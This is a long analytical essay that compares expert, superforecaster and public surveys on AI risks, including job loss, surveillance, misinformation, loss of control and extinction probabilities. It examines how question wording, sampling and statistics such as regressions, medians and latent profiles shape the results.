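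If "concern" follows value more closely than personal risk, that would help explain why Pew's experts were much less concerned about job loss than the American public. An expert can expect many jobs to disappear and still find this acceptable, perhaps because the jobs are dull or better ones will replace them, though nobody asked the German experts for their reasons.

Another scenario supports the second explanation. The experts thought it somewhat likely that AI "creates many jobs" (16), while the public thought it unlikely (−31). So the experts expected both losses and gains, and the public expected mostly losses. This difference may also explain the mismatch in Pew's job forecasts. Part of the apparent disagreement about the value of work may therefore be a factual disagreement about whether new jobs will follow.

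The public's value ratings were 16 points lower than the experts' on average, but 36 points lower for job destruction. The additional gap of about 21 points may reflect something particular to jobs, or it could be due to chance.

#### Loss of control

The pattern is reversed for loss of control. Both groups thought it would be bad (−46 and −51), but the public leaned towards thinking it would happen and the experts leaned towards thinking it would not. The small expert sample can't explain the 42-point gap in likelihood. Loss of control ranked 8th in risk for the public and 18th for the experts, though the 13-point gap between their risk scores could be due to chance.

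The public rated seven of the 71 scenarios over 30 points more likely than the experts did. In these, AI destroys humanity, makes people lonely, escapes human control, becomes conscious, becomes omniscient, regards humans as a threat or makes society lazy. The public was readier than the experts to believe frightening scenarios in particular, rather than AI scenarios in general, since the experts gave the higher likelihood rating to 50 of the 71.

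Evidence should do more to settle this dispute than the one over jobs, because people who already agree that an outcome would be terrible mainly need to learn how likely it is. The evidence could change either group's mind. These experts answered in early 2023, and nothing in the ratings shows that they were right.

#### Surveillance

Both groups thought AI surveillance of private life was likely, risky and bad. Their ratings differed by no more than 16 points on any measure, and the experts rated its value more negatively than the public did, contrary to the common picture of a worried public and relaxed experts.

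It fits even less well for surveillance in public places. The experts gave this a value of −51 and the public −22, and it ranked 8th in risk for the experts but 23rd for the public. The public clearly distinguished between being watched at home and being watched in the street. The experts may have made the same distinction, but their 16-point difference is too small to confirm it. The public also rated AI that "prevents crimes" more favourably than the experts did (12 against −3), so perhaps many Germans think of street surveillance as protection. But the gap on crime prevention could be due to chance, and the survey had no question about what people thought the cameras were for.

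#### News and unequal treatment

The experts were also more worried than the public about AI-written news, which they rated as more likely, riskier and worse. The gap is just over 25 points for likelihood and smaller for the other two ratings, so the German figures alone would be weak evidence. But Pew's experts were also more pessimistic than the American public about AI's effect on news, and two separate surveys in different countries are stronger evidence than one.

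The experts placed bias ("prefers certain groups of people") seventh among the 71 risks, while the public placed it around 35th. Pew's experts also ranked bias higher than the public did. A likely reason for the gap in the German study is that the public barely leaned towards expecting AI to favour some groups (13), whereas the experts considered it likely (67). This is one of the largest gaps in likelihood on the list.

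### What the risk and value ratings measure

Respondents rated each scenario's risk "for you personally", which could make the comparison between experts and the public misleading, because a professor and a cashier who agree about AI's effect on employment may face very different risks themselves. But respondents do not seem to have taken the phrase literally. Both groups rated the risk of "destroys many jobs" in the high forties, while the public rated "threatens my professional future" at only 15 and the experts rated it at −13. If people had been rating the danger to their own livelihoods, the two scenarios should have scored much closer together. Some of the public will have retired, but this cannot explain the experts' ratings.

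Brauner and colleagues also asked how harmful each development would be for society, but dropped these answers because they matched the personal risk ratings very closely in both groups. This is some evidence that the risks would have ranked in a similar order if people had rated the risk to society instead. It could also mean that respondents rushing through 15 scenarios barely noticed the difference between the questions.

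The public gave "creates many jobs" a risk of 29 and a value of −5. It is hard to see why anyone would object to more jobs, so many respondents must have been reacting to something else, perhaps to the idea of AI being in charge of employment or to AI in general. They were asked to assume that the development had come true, but their existing feelings about AI could still affect their ratings. Those feelings may also explain some of the public's dislike of job destruction.

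The public also rated the destruction of humanity (−43) as less bad than AI making political decisions (−50). Few people can have meant this. Probably some didn't take the scenario seriously and others answered carelessly, which pulls an average towards zero. The researchers removed people who answered very fast or failed an attention check, but one check will not catch everyone.

Careless answers could also help explain why the experts' average ratings are more spread out than the public's, ranging from −60 to 78 for risk, compared with −23 to 68. Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts have a more differentiated view of AI. That is plausible, and chance variation in the small expert sample explains only a little of the extra spread. But the public respondents, who were panel members paid about one euro each, may have made fewer distinctions because they had less reason to think about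 every item. The experts volunteered to answer questions about their own field and probably answered more carefully.

The groups also read the scenarios in different languages, the public in German and the experts in English, although 77 of the 119 experts lived in Germany. A translated phrase can sound harsher or milder than the original. That difference in tone is unlikely to produce a 42-point gap, but it could move an item several places in the ranking.

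The groups differed in age and gender as well as in their knowledge of AI. The experts had a median age of 36.5, and 78% were men, while the public had a median age of 51 and was about half female. Brauner and colleagues found that demographic factors influenced the German public's ratings of risk, benefit and value, so some of the gap may reflect age and gender, which the comparison did not adjust for.

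It is unknown whether people in other countries would give similar answers. In PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner said that the public's caution might reflect "German Angst" or the choice of topics, and that the researchers would like to repeat the study elsewhere.

### How much weight each group gives to risk

The preprint's abstract highlights a different finding, that the public gives risk half the weight it gives benefit, while experts give it a third. If this were true of how experts judge particular uses of AI, it would be an important reason for disagreement, because the two groups could accept the same estimates of risk and benefit and still reach different verdicts.

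The result comes from a regression, a statistical method used here to estimate how much a person's value rating changes with their risk and benefit ratings. Brauner and colleagues first averaged each person's 15 ratings into one score each for how risky, how beneficial and how good they found AI. If two experts see equal benefit in AI but one rates it 10 points riskier, the regression predicts that this expert's value rating will be about 2 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is almost 4 points.

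The researchers also ran the regression using averages for each scenario instead of each person. This shows what happens when a group considers one scenario riskier than another, and the difference between experts and the public nearly disappears.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing people** | | |
| Weight of risk | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| **Comparing scenarios** | | |
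| Weight of risk | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Across people, the two groups seem to weigh risk differently. Their risk weights are 0.17 apart, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. The researchers' own test cannot show this, because they added group membership to a joint regression, which shows only whether one group's value ratings are higher overall after allowing for risk and benefit. Across scenarios, neither the weight of risk nor the weight of benefit differs between the groups by more than chance could explain.

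In the analysis of individuals, experts who think AI is risky in general still tend to think fairly well of it, perhaps because people who choose to work on a technology usually have some faith in it. But in the analysis of scenarios, when the experts as a group considered a particular use risky, they rated it lower by about as much as the public did. The scenario results contradict Petrova's claim that a high risk hardly affected experts' enthusiasm for a tool if its benefits were also high. Benefit counted about 1.6 times as much as risk in the experts' ratings and 1.4 times as much in the public's.

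A ranking of AI risks compares uses of AI, not people, so the comparison of scenarios is the relevant one. On that evidence, the experts' verdicts differed from the public's mainly because the two groups saw different amounts of risk and benefit in each use, not because the experts gave less weight to the risks they saw.

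## Other surveys of AI scientists and technology experts set beside public polls

Two surveys of AI researchers, with 4,260 and 2,352 respondents, were far larger than the German study. Both suggest that experts and the public differ less over AI's harms than over its benefits.

### The same three harms at the top

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in more than 90 countries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those from existing surveys of the British public. More than three-quarters of the researchers worked in universities. The response rate was 7.6%, compared with 13% in Pew's expert survey.

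The public's answers about harms come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's official statistics agency. ONS (2023) asked adults how AI could negatively affect their lives and let them choose more than one answer. ONS (2026) repeated the question in June 2026. The percentages for researchers come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

| Possible harm | Public 2023, % | Public rank | Researchers 2024, % | Researcher rank | Public 2026, % |
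|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data without consent | 72 | 1 | 65 | 2 | 77 |
| Fake news and misinformation | 68 | 2 | 77 | 1 | 81 |
| Cybercrime | 60 | 3 | 59 | 3 | 63 |

Researchers and the public rank the same three harms highest, and the two groups' figures differ by at most nine points. They ordered the top two differently, but by 2026 the public's order matched the one researchers gave in 2024.

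The lists diverge from fourth place on. The researchers' fourth concern was that AI would reduce social interaction (47%). The lower places are also harder to compare because the public survey asked about "your life" and the UCL survey asked about people's lives in general. This difference in wording probably matters little for fake news, which can reach anyone, but more for jobs. Among working adults in the 2023 survey, 32% thought AI could put their own job at risk.

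The two groups were much further apart when they weighed AI's benefits against its risks. Among researchers, 54% saw more benefits, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Among the public in 2023, 14% saw more benefits, 43% saw them as equal and 28% saw more risks. ONS (2024) got almost the same answers from the public between April and June 2024, so the year between the surveys does not explain the difference. Leaving out the 12% who didn't know in 2024 widens the gap slightly, with 31% of the remaining public seeing more risks.

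The groups chose the leading harms about equally often but judged AI as a whole differently, probably because researchers expected much more good from it. Three-quarters of researchers thought AI would increase access to education, compared with 25% of the public, and 57% thought it would improve access to healthcare, compared with 31% of the public. More than a third of the public thought AI could do nothing positive for them.

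Some of this gap also comes from the wording. People who have finished their education may not expect AI to improve their own access to it, and 57% of those aged 70 or over saw no possible benefit to themselves. But even among British adults with degrees, only 35% expected better access to learning and 39% better access to healthcare. There was also a wide gap on the question comparing benefits with risks, which did not mention the respondent's own life.

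"Don't know" answers can create a gap between experts and the public. When asked about training data, 47% of academic researchers said AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train models on text or images, compared with 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Among those who had an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

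The share of the British public who see more risks than benefits in AI has risen since the UCL survey, from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. The gap with researchers may have widened, unless researchers have also become more pessimistic.

### High hopes and high fears in the same person

*AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, sorts 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample into attitude types. The researchers looked for people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks but still think the risks are large.

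*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) is a doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier version of the analysis. Its AI experts are corresponding authors, based at US institutions, of AI-related papers published between 2010 and 2020. Bao emailed 29,655 of them in March and April 2022, and 8% completed the survey. The dissertation compares them with Americans surveyed in 2020, so both groups answered before ChatGPT appeared.

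Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain").

| AI will ... | Scientists, mean | Public, mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | | | |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| worsen societal inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
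| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| **Benefits** | | | |
| improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| help fight terrorism threats | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| reduce bias in human decision-making | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Both groups gave the five risks an average rating of 4.6 and ranked them in the same order, except that the public's top two were tied. The rank correlation (rho) is 0.97, and two unrelated orderings of five items would agree this closely only one time in 60. The scientists rated the benefits almost a point higher on average than the public did, and the two groups differed most on the economy.

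These ratings measure how likely people thought each outcome was, so they do not show which risks they considered worst. Both groups expected AI to displace workers, as in the German study, but the scientists were much more optimistic about the economy, as in Pew's survey.

Averages cannot show whether the same people expect both benefits and harms. Suppose half of a group gives every risk a 7 and every benefit a 1, and the other half does the reverse. Both averages are then 4, the same as if everyone had answered 4 to everything. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticises research on public attitudes to AI for relying almost entirely on methods with this limitation.

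Bao, Calice and Brossard used latent profile analysis, which looks for people with similar patterns of answers. The method treats the population as a mixture of a few hidden types, each with its own typical rating for every question. In its usual form, the probability density of one person's whole set of ratings, y, is

f(y) = Σₖ πₖ × ∏ⱼ N(yⱼ; μₖⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here πₖ is the share of people who belong to type k, μₖⱼ is that type's average rating on question j, and N is a bell curve around that average with variance σⱼ². Software finds the shares and averages that make the observed answers most probable, then estimates each person's chance of belonging to each type. Researchers repeat this with two types, then three, then four or more. They usually choose a number that fits the data well without adding types that contribute little, then name the types based on their averages. Choosing the number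 and the names therefore takes some judgement.

Ambivalent people rate both the benefits and the risks as likely, while positive people rate the benefits as likely and the risks as unlikely. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, compared with 21.2% of the public, and 20.6% were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public.

Together, about 62% of the scientists and 26% of the public expected large benefits. Two-thirds of the scientists who expected large benefits also expected large harms, so a poll that asked only about benefits would make the scientists look more enthusiastic than they were. This matters for policy because scientists who expect both may want rapid progress and strict rules, while those who expect large benefits without large harms have little reason to want new safeguards.

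The size of the ambivalent group does not seem to depend much on the method. For the dissertation, Bao grouped the scientists' ratings into three levels and used latent class analysis, a related method for answers in categories. This classified 41% of the scientists as ambivalent and 23% as "supportive", meaning they expected high benefits and low risks.

Newer surveys suggest that public ambivalence about AI is still common. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% agreed with both. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports similar ambivalence in Britain, even among the people who used AI most.

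### Privacy, jobs and elections by 2040

The UCL and Wisconsin surveys give little reason to think that experts and the public rank AI's harms very differently, but an older comparison from Elon University in North Carolina gives more reason to think so. In 2024, the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center published public and expert answers about how AI would affect various parts of life by 2040. The public answers came from a nationally representative survey of US adults. The expert answers came from what the center called a "non-scientific global canvassing" of technology experts, so they represent only the people who took part.

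The table shows the seven areas among the top eight concerns of both groups. Each percentage is the share of each group that expected AI's effect to be more negative than positive, and the ranks compare only these seven areas.

| Area | Public, % | Public rank | Experts, % | Expert rank | Level gap | Level gap minus the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66 | 1 | 79 | 1 | −13 | −2 |
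| Employment opportunities | 55 | 2 | 43 | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| Politics and elections | 51 | 3 | 67 | 3 | −16 | −5 |
| Relationships with others | 46 | 4 | 46 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Basic human rights | 41 | 5 | 54 | 4 | −13 | −2 |
| Civility in society | 40 | 6 | 52 | 5 | −12 | −1 |
| Wealth inequality | 37 | 7 | 70 | 2 | −33 | −22 |

The rank correlation is 0, compared with 0.68 for Pew's seven concerns. Most of the disagreement is over employment, which the public ranked second and the experts last, and wealth inequality, which the experts ranked second and the public last. Without those two areas, the correlation would be 0.7. It might also have been higher across all 15 areas in the public survey, because the comparison leaves out the areas that worried neither group much, where their rankings would have been similar.

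On average, Elon's experts were 11 points more negative than the public, while Pew's were 11 points less concerned. The surveys recruited different experts and asked different questions, and either difference could have caused the reversal. These conflicting results are a good reason to distrust any general statement that experts worry less about AI than the public does.

The finding about jobs holds despite the reversal. After allowing for the average gap, the public was 23 points more worried about jobs than experts were in Elon's comparison and 20 points more worried in Pew's. The German value ratings show the same pattern, so in three surveys with different experts and questions, the public gave job loss more weight relative to other harms than experts did.

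The gap on inequality has much less support. On Bao's seven-point scale, scientists and the public rated the likelihood of worse inequality almost equally, at 4.5 and 4.3. Elon's experts may have been unusual in this respect. Some may also have classed lost wages under inequality, where a member of the public would have classed them under jobs.

Both groups gave elections the same rank, but the experts were 16 points more negative, in line with Pew's result. Both of Elon's groups ranked privacy first, which fits how high personal data placed in the British and UCL answers.

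The experts in Elon's survey were more likely than the public to think AI would help people get knowledge from accurate, trusted sources, but the researchers in UCL's survey were most concerned about misinformation. These views are compatible because AI could make good information easier to find and fake information easier to produce.

The experts also answered some questions that the public was not asked. In one about warfare, 61% expected AI to have a more negative than positive effect, and 14% expected the opposite. If included in the ranking, warfare would have been the experts' fourth concern.

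### The single greatest worry

Neither Bao's ten effects nor the leading concerns in Elon's comparison include human extinction or loss of control. The UCL team asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", to see what they would mention without a list.

Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting, reading thousands of answers and assigning them to categories by hand. Each answer could go into up to three of the 50 categories. The percentages add up to 137, so the average answer went into about 1.4 categories. The table lists the four most common worries and some others relevant to the comparison with the public.

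| Worry | % of answers | Place among the 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 | 1 |
| Misuse | 9.9 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 | 3 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1 | 4 |
| Bias | 4.5 | 8 |
| Privacy | 4.0 | 9 (tied) |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 | 9 (tied) |
| Power concentration | 3.9 | 13 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 | 16 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 | 38 (tied) |

"Existential risk" covers fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. "Alignment and control" covers the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. "Disempowerment" covers people losing agency or meaning because of automation.

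O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI and its researchers are much more "normal" than public debate suggests. They borrow the term from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, powerful but comparable to earlier inventions such as electricity, and that people can keep it under control. On this view, most researchers worry about how people will use AI and who will profit from it, and the few who talk about extinction get far too much attention.

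The answers show that researchers' worries are varied and mostly about everyday harms. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Surveys that supply a list of outcomes can miss such worries.

But a question about the single greatest worry counts only first choices. If 1,000 researchers all considered misinformation the most worrying risk and extinction the second, none of them would mention extinction in answer to the UCL question. If they rated a list of ten risks instead, extinction would come second. A first choice also doesn't show how likely or how severe someone thinks a risk is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5%, the median Grace and colleagues found, could still answer "fake news" because it is already happening.

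The 3% figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together account for 8.4% of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Combined, they could rank above jobs and just below misinformation. Karanam similarly writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

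Combining categories would also move other worries up the ranking. Power concentration, profit-driven development and the conduct of technology companies add up to as much as 9.2%. There is no single correct way to divide the answers, so the order of the middle places means little. It is more certain that misuse ranks first, but few of the researchers who mentioned it said what kind they feared. Some may have meant fraud and others weapons or surveillance, which has no category of its own.

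With 50 categories, small percentages are inevitable, and even the most common worry got only 10.6%. Loss of control ranked 16th out of 50, which is not especially low. It ranked 18th out of 71 for risk when the German experts rated a supplied list. The two studies are too different for a precise comparison, but the open question may have affected the worry's percentage more than its rank.

An open question can also produce a much larger figure. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,263 British adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Misuse and online harms came up in 32% of the interviews, jobs in 31%, safety and catastrophic risk in 26%, and privacy in 18%. The 26% is almost eight times the researchers' 3.4%, which could suggest that the public is much more worried about catastrophe.

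That conclusion would be wrong because YouGov's respondents could raise many topics in a conversation of up to 12 questions, while UCL's researchers had to name one. YouGov's category was also much broader, since it included military uses of AI and any large-scale harm. Its respondents had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer about AI, so they do not represent the British public. The UCL team did not ask the public its own question, so the 3% cannot show whether researchers rank existential risk higher or lower than other people do.

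Researchers' answers also vary with what they expect AI to become. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to mention hype (2% versus 10%). The majority view that AGI is inevitable seems at odds with the idea that researchers see AI as a normal technology, though the survey did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive.

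The response rate was also low, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly. The survey took place in mid-2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so researchers' worries may have changed since then.

O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". There may be good arguments for that, but a count of first choices is not enough to justify it. A rare worry can deserve much attention if the harm is severe and likely enough, and the open-ended question did not measure severity or likelihood.

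## What experts, forecasters and the public expect on loss of control and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. It has put some of the same questions to experts, the public and superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments on world politics.

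### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. They estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other online, with cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

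The table shows median estimates for 2100. The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 10 | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
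| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, with the gap on AI extinction more than five times the gap on nuclear extinction. But the specialists' estimates were between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both risks, and both groups considered AI the greater one. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like a difference in general pessimism, which affects how high the estimates are but not how the risks are ranked.

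Some decisions depend on the ratio between the two groups' estimates, and others on the percentages themselves. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead researcher points out that a cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected deaths. A government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% needs the percentages. The risk is already below that limit by the superforecasters' estimate, but the government would have to cut it by more than half by the experts' estimate.

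Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the full report, commenting on the institute's announcement, note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, they add, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and parts of that movement have worried about AI for years. Karger also describes selection in the other direction. Some very worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

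Months of argument changed few minds, though the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures can't represent experts or forecasters in general, but they show how much well-informed people can disagree.

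The tournament's short-range questions offer a partial check on who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, though both underestimated how fast AI would progress. This is some reason to trust either group over the public on near-term questions, but it doesn't settle who is right about 2100. Karger found that participants who disagreed sharply about extinction had made similar short-range forecasts, so the accuracy of those forecasts could hardly show whose view on extinction to believe.

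### From 2% to one in 30 million

The institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through a website that pays research participants. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the experts and the superforecasters, which could suggest that the public sees the danger much as people who study it do.

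The researchers then asked the same people to answer by completing the phrase "1 in X", and showed them about ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than the median in the first format. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

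The second answer isn't necessarily better. People who write "2%" may mean only that something is very unlikely, because few people have a feel for the difference between 2% and 0.002%. But the examples probably lowered the answers as well. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents picked the lowest odds that remained. Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

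The public's 2% is therefore weak evidence that the public agrees with experts. It could mean that lay people consider AI extinction a serious possibility, or about as likely as a meteorite landing on their house. At the time of the interview, the researchers had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. People who work with probabilities should be less easily swayed by how a question is presented, but it probably still affects them. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%.

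Two surveys of the public can also differ widely even when they use the same format. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, several times the tournament's 2%. The most common answer was about 1%, so a newspaper could accurately report either 15% or 1% as what Americans think.

### Why the average is three times the median

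Before these comparisons, the most quoted figure was the median 5% chance that AI researchers gave for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean of the same 1,321 answers was 16.2%.

The mean is higher than the median because a probability cannot go below zero. Someone who disagrees with a 5% estimate can be at most five points lower but up to 95 points higher, so the high answers pull the mean up. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so their answers averaged between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged between 27% and 32%.

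The median better describes a typical researcher. But if a policymaker considers every researcher equally credible, the overall probability is the mean of their answers, because there is a real chance that one of the worried researchers is right. Careless answers affect the mean more than the median. If one in ten respondents typed "50" to mean they had no idea, those answers alone would add five percentage points to the mean.

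The question also set no deadline, and it combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expected machines to take over in 300 years without killing anyone could have given a high number. Because the question included disempowerment, the 5% is a better measure of fears about loss of control than the tournament's extinction figures, but the two aren't directly comparable. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

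### Smaller disasters, and a less worried public

The newest set of matching questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters. The public group has about 1,400 members, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

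In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Pew found the opposite for "major harm to humans", which 35% of the public and 20% of the experts considered extremely or very likely. The public's figure is 35% in both studies by coincidence. Pew's is the share of people who gave one of those two answers, whereas LEAP's is the median probability people gave. The studies also asked about different events, and LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is lower than the toll of many plane crashes.

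The public's figure may be lower partly because the public expects AI to advance more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an earlier LEAP wave in which panelists forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups that expected capable AI sooner also gave higher odds of a harmful event. A pattern across three groups is only suggestive, but the explanation is plausible. If it's right, some of the public's lower concern reflects doubt about AI's capabilities rather than confidence in its safety.

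The superforecasters' 70% contrasts with their scepticism in the tournament. They seem to doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, but they think it will probably kill 50 people. Most of the harm that LEAP's forecasters expected would not involve a dramatic loss of control. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

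LEAP also asked about a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, with AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's summary of this wave gives the experts' medians but no public figure.

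| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For both 2050 and 2100, the experts thought rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe five times as likely. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

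Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts gave 10% for 2100, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. The later figure is lower despite major advances in AI between the two surveys, most likely because LEAP recruited a broader group, including many economists, and relied less on people with ties to effective altruism.

LEAP's early results can't be used to combine the two rows into one forecast, because their 23% figure for the rapid future is not the probability of that future and so can't be multiplied by 10%. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid future a 23% chance. Readers then pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would *choose* that future in 2030 as the closest match to reality. A person might answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it,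 or they might give the same answer while unsure. The institute has since corrected its wording.

### American opinion in September 2026

In three polls in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans about similar fears but did not ask for numerical estimates. Shortly before the polls, a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on leading companies to slow down together (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

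Between September 13 and 15, the polling firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The partisan difference was modest, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

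Nobody knows what probability a respondent has in mind when choosing "moderate". Karger recounts that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%. By that standard a moderate risk might be 30% or more, while a superforecaster might apply the same word to 2%. The word "could" adds to the uncertainty, because some of the 17% may have been almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, and others only that it will be able to do so.

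CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS's question is closer to loss of control than Politico's, since an AI system might harm people without threatening human survival.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline therefore includes the 35% who were only somewhat concerned. The question's wording also included both "could" and "potentially", so people could easily be somewhat concerned even if they thought the threat very unlikely.

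The September news may have temporarily raised all these figures, but it had little effect on people's overall view of AI. When Quinnipiac repeated a general question from March, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, down from 55%.

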